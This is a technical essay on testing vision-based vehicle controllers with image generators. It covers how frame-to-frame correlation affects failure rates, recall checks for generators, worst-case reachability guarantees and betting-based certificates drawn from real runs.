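A generator that produces every kind of image at the right frequency can still give the wrong failure rate, because the rate also depends on how images follow one another. Suppose one latent code in a hundred gives an image that misleads the controller, whatever the vehicle's state, and five such images in a row cause a failure. The probability that five given consecutive frames all mislead the controller is 0.01^5, or 10^−10, if the tester draws a new code for every frame, but 0.01 if the tester draws one code and keeps it for the whole episode.

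Real conditions usually lie between these extremes. If a bad frame follows another bad frame with probability q, the probability of five in a row is 0.01 × q^4.

| Chance that a bad frame follows a bad one | Probability of five bad frames |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent codes) | 10^−10 |
| 0.1 | 10^−6 |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10^−4 |
| 0.9 | 7 × 10^−3 |
| 1 (one code per episode) | 10^−2 |

In every row, one frame in a hundred is bad, so no test of single images could distinguish the rows. The total variation distance between real and generated data could be zero for single images but about 0.01 for sequences.

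Driving research also treats the duration of errors as important. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car that often failed to detect the vehicle ahead could still avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines dangerous errors as patterns over a whole drive, such as missing a nearby object in at least 30 per cent of frames. By contrast, *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) computes the probability of a run by multiplying one perception probability per frame, each depending on the current state. If the state omits a lasting cause such as glare, this calculation treats the resulting errors as independent.

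A tester can make Gaussian codes persist without changing the distribution of any single code:

z_{t+1} = ρ z_t + √(1 − ρ²) e_t

Here e_t is a fresh Gaussian code and ρ is the correlation between successive frames. Setting ρ = 0 gives independent codes, and ρ = 1 holds one code for the whole episode. With one frame per second and ρ = 0.9, the correlation falls to 0.12 after 20 seconds. Importance weights must then use the density of each code given the previous one. Different entries of the code may need different values of ρ, because daylight barely changes during an episode while a puddle passes in seconds. The tester would have to estimate these values from recorded sequences. No value of ρ reproduces the regular repetition of the centreline dashes, so their position needs its own rule of motion.

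### Checking whether real images have a match

Katz and colleagues check the generator directly with a measure they call recall. For each training image o_i, taken in state s_i, they find the distance to the nearest image that the generator can make:

d_i = min over z of ‖o_i − G(z, s_i)‖

Recall is the share of training images for which d_i is below a chosen limit. The generator is small enough for a verification tool to find the minimum distance almost exactly, so a large d_i means that no close match exists.

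The measure revealed mode collapse in one of the two small generators, whose worst match lacked large parts of a centreline dash. The other generator's worst match had only a slightly tilted edge line. Narrowing the range of the codes to remove images with artefacts did not noticeably reduce recall.

A small distance can still affect the controller's output. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. Julian and colleagues drove the aircraft off the taxiway with noise that changed each of the 128 pixels by at most 3.5 per cent, a distance of at most 0.4. A real image could therefore lie within 0.4 of a generated one and still lead to a very different steering command.

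Recall also doesn't measure frequency. A generator that draws a dash once in a million images can have the same recall as one that draws dashes as often as the camera records them. Similarly, cutting the codes' range barely changed recall, but it removed 36 per cent of the prior's probability, which could greatly change a failure rate.

The number of images also limits the check. Even if all 10,000 images had a close match, the true share without one could be as high as 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is 300 times a failure rate of one in a million. This bound applies to uniformly sampled states, not to the states that occur in real taxiing. Because the images came from the training set, a generator that had memorised them would match them all.

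### Taking the worst case over codes

Ma, Wu and colleagues avoid the latent prior altogether in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*. They write h(s, ω) for the image that the real camera records in state s and surroundings ω, and assume that some generated image is always close to it:

for every s and ω, min over z of ‖h(s, ω) − G(z, s)‖ ≤ ε

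From a given starting state, the method computes all the states the vehicle could reach in the next step, allowing for every code and every image within ε of a generated one. It repeats this for K steps. If the assumption holds and the model of the vehicle's motion is right, the real vehicle must stay within the computed set, so the starting state is safe for K steps when that set contains no unsafe state.

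Probability enters only through the starting states. The method draws N of them independently from their real distribution and counts the number V that it can prove safe. The theorem states that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ,

probability of a safe start ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, which makes the last term 0.030. Even if every start passed, the theorem would guarantee only that at least 97 per cent of starts are safe. An exact binomial limit would raise this to 99.85 per cent. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would still require about three million starts, all of them proved safe.

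They tested the assumption in three simulators, for taxiing, lane following and drone flight, and on a small physical car. For each image in a separate test set, they used gradient descent to search for the latent code whose generated image was closest to it. They repeated this for generators with 2 to 64 latent entries. The average squared error per pixel fell rapidly as the number of entries grew. The search may miss the best code, so the true errors could be smaller.

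However, the assumption concerns the worst image, and the average error can be low even when one image is matched badly. If 999 images of 128 pixels have a mean squared error of 0.0001 and one has an error of 0.1, the average is only 0.0002. But the bad match is at a distance of 3.6, so ε must be at least 3.6. A test set also cannot rule out worse matches among unrecorded images.

The worst case covers any dependence between frames, because it includes both codes that persist and codes that change at every step. But the method ignores how often images occur. In the example with five bad frames, it could not prove any start safe, whether the failure probability was 10^−10 or 10^−2. The proofs also need small networks, and Ma and colleagues name low-resolution grey images and short latent codes as limitations.

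### Evidence from real runs

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators without assuming that they are accurate. For each candidate failure rate μ, their method starts with a wealth of 1. After every real run, it multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y − μ)

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is a bet placed before the run. If μ is the true rate, the wealth has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so the method rejects any μ for which it does. Simulators only help to choose the bets. Poor ones make the final range of failure rates wider but do not invalidate it. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the ranges were on average about half as wide as those from other methods.

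For very rare failures, even perfect bets save few real runs. A run without a failure can multiply the wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ), so rejecting a failure rate μ of one in a million takes about three million failure-free real runs. At 20 seconds each, that is almost two years of continuous taxiing.
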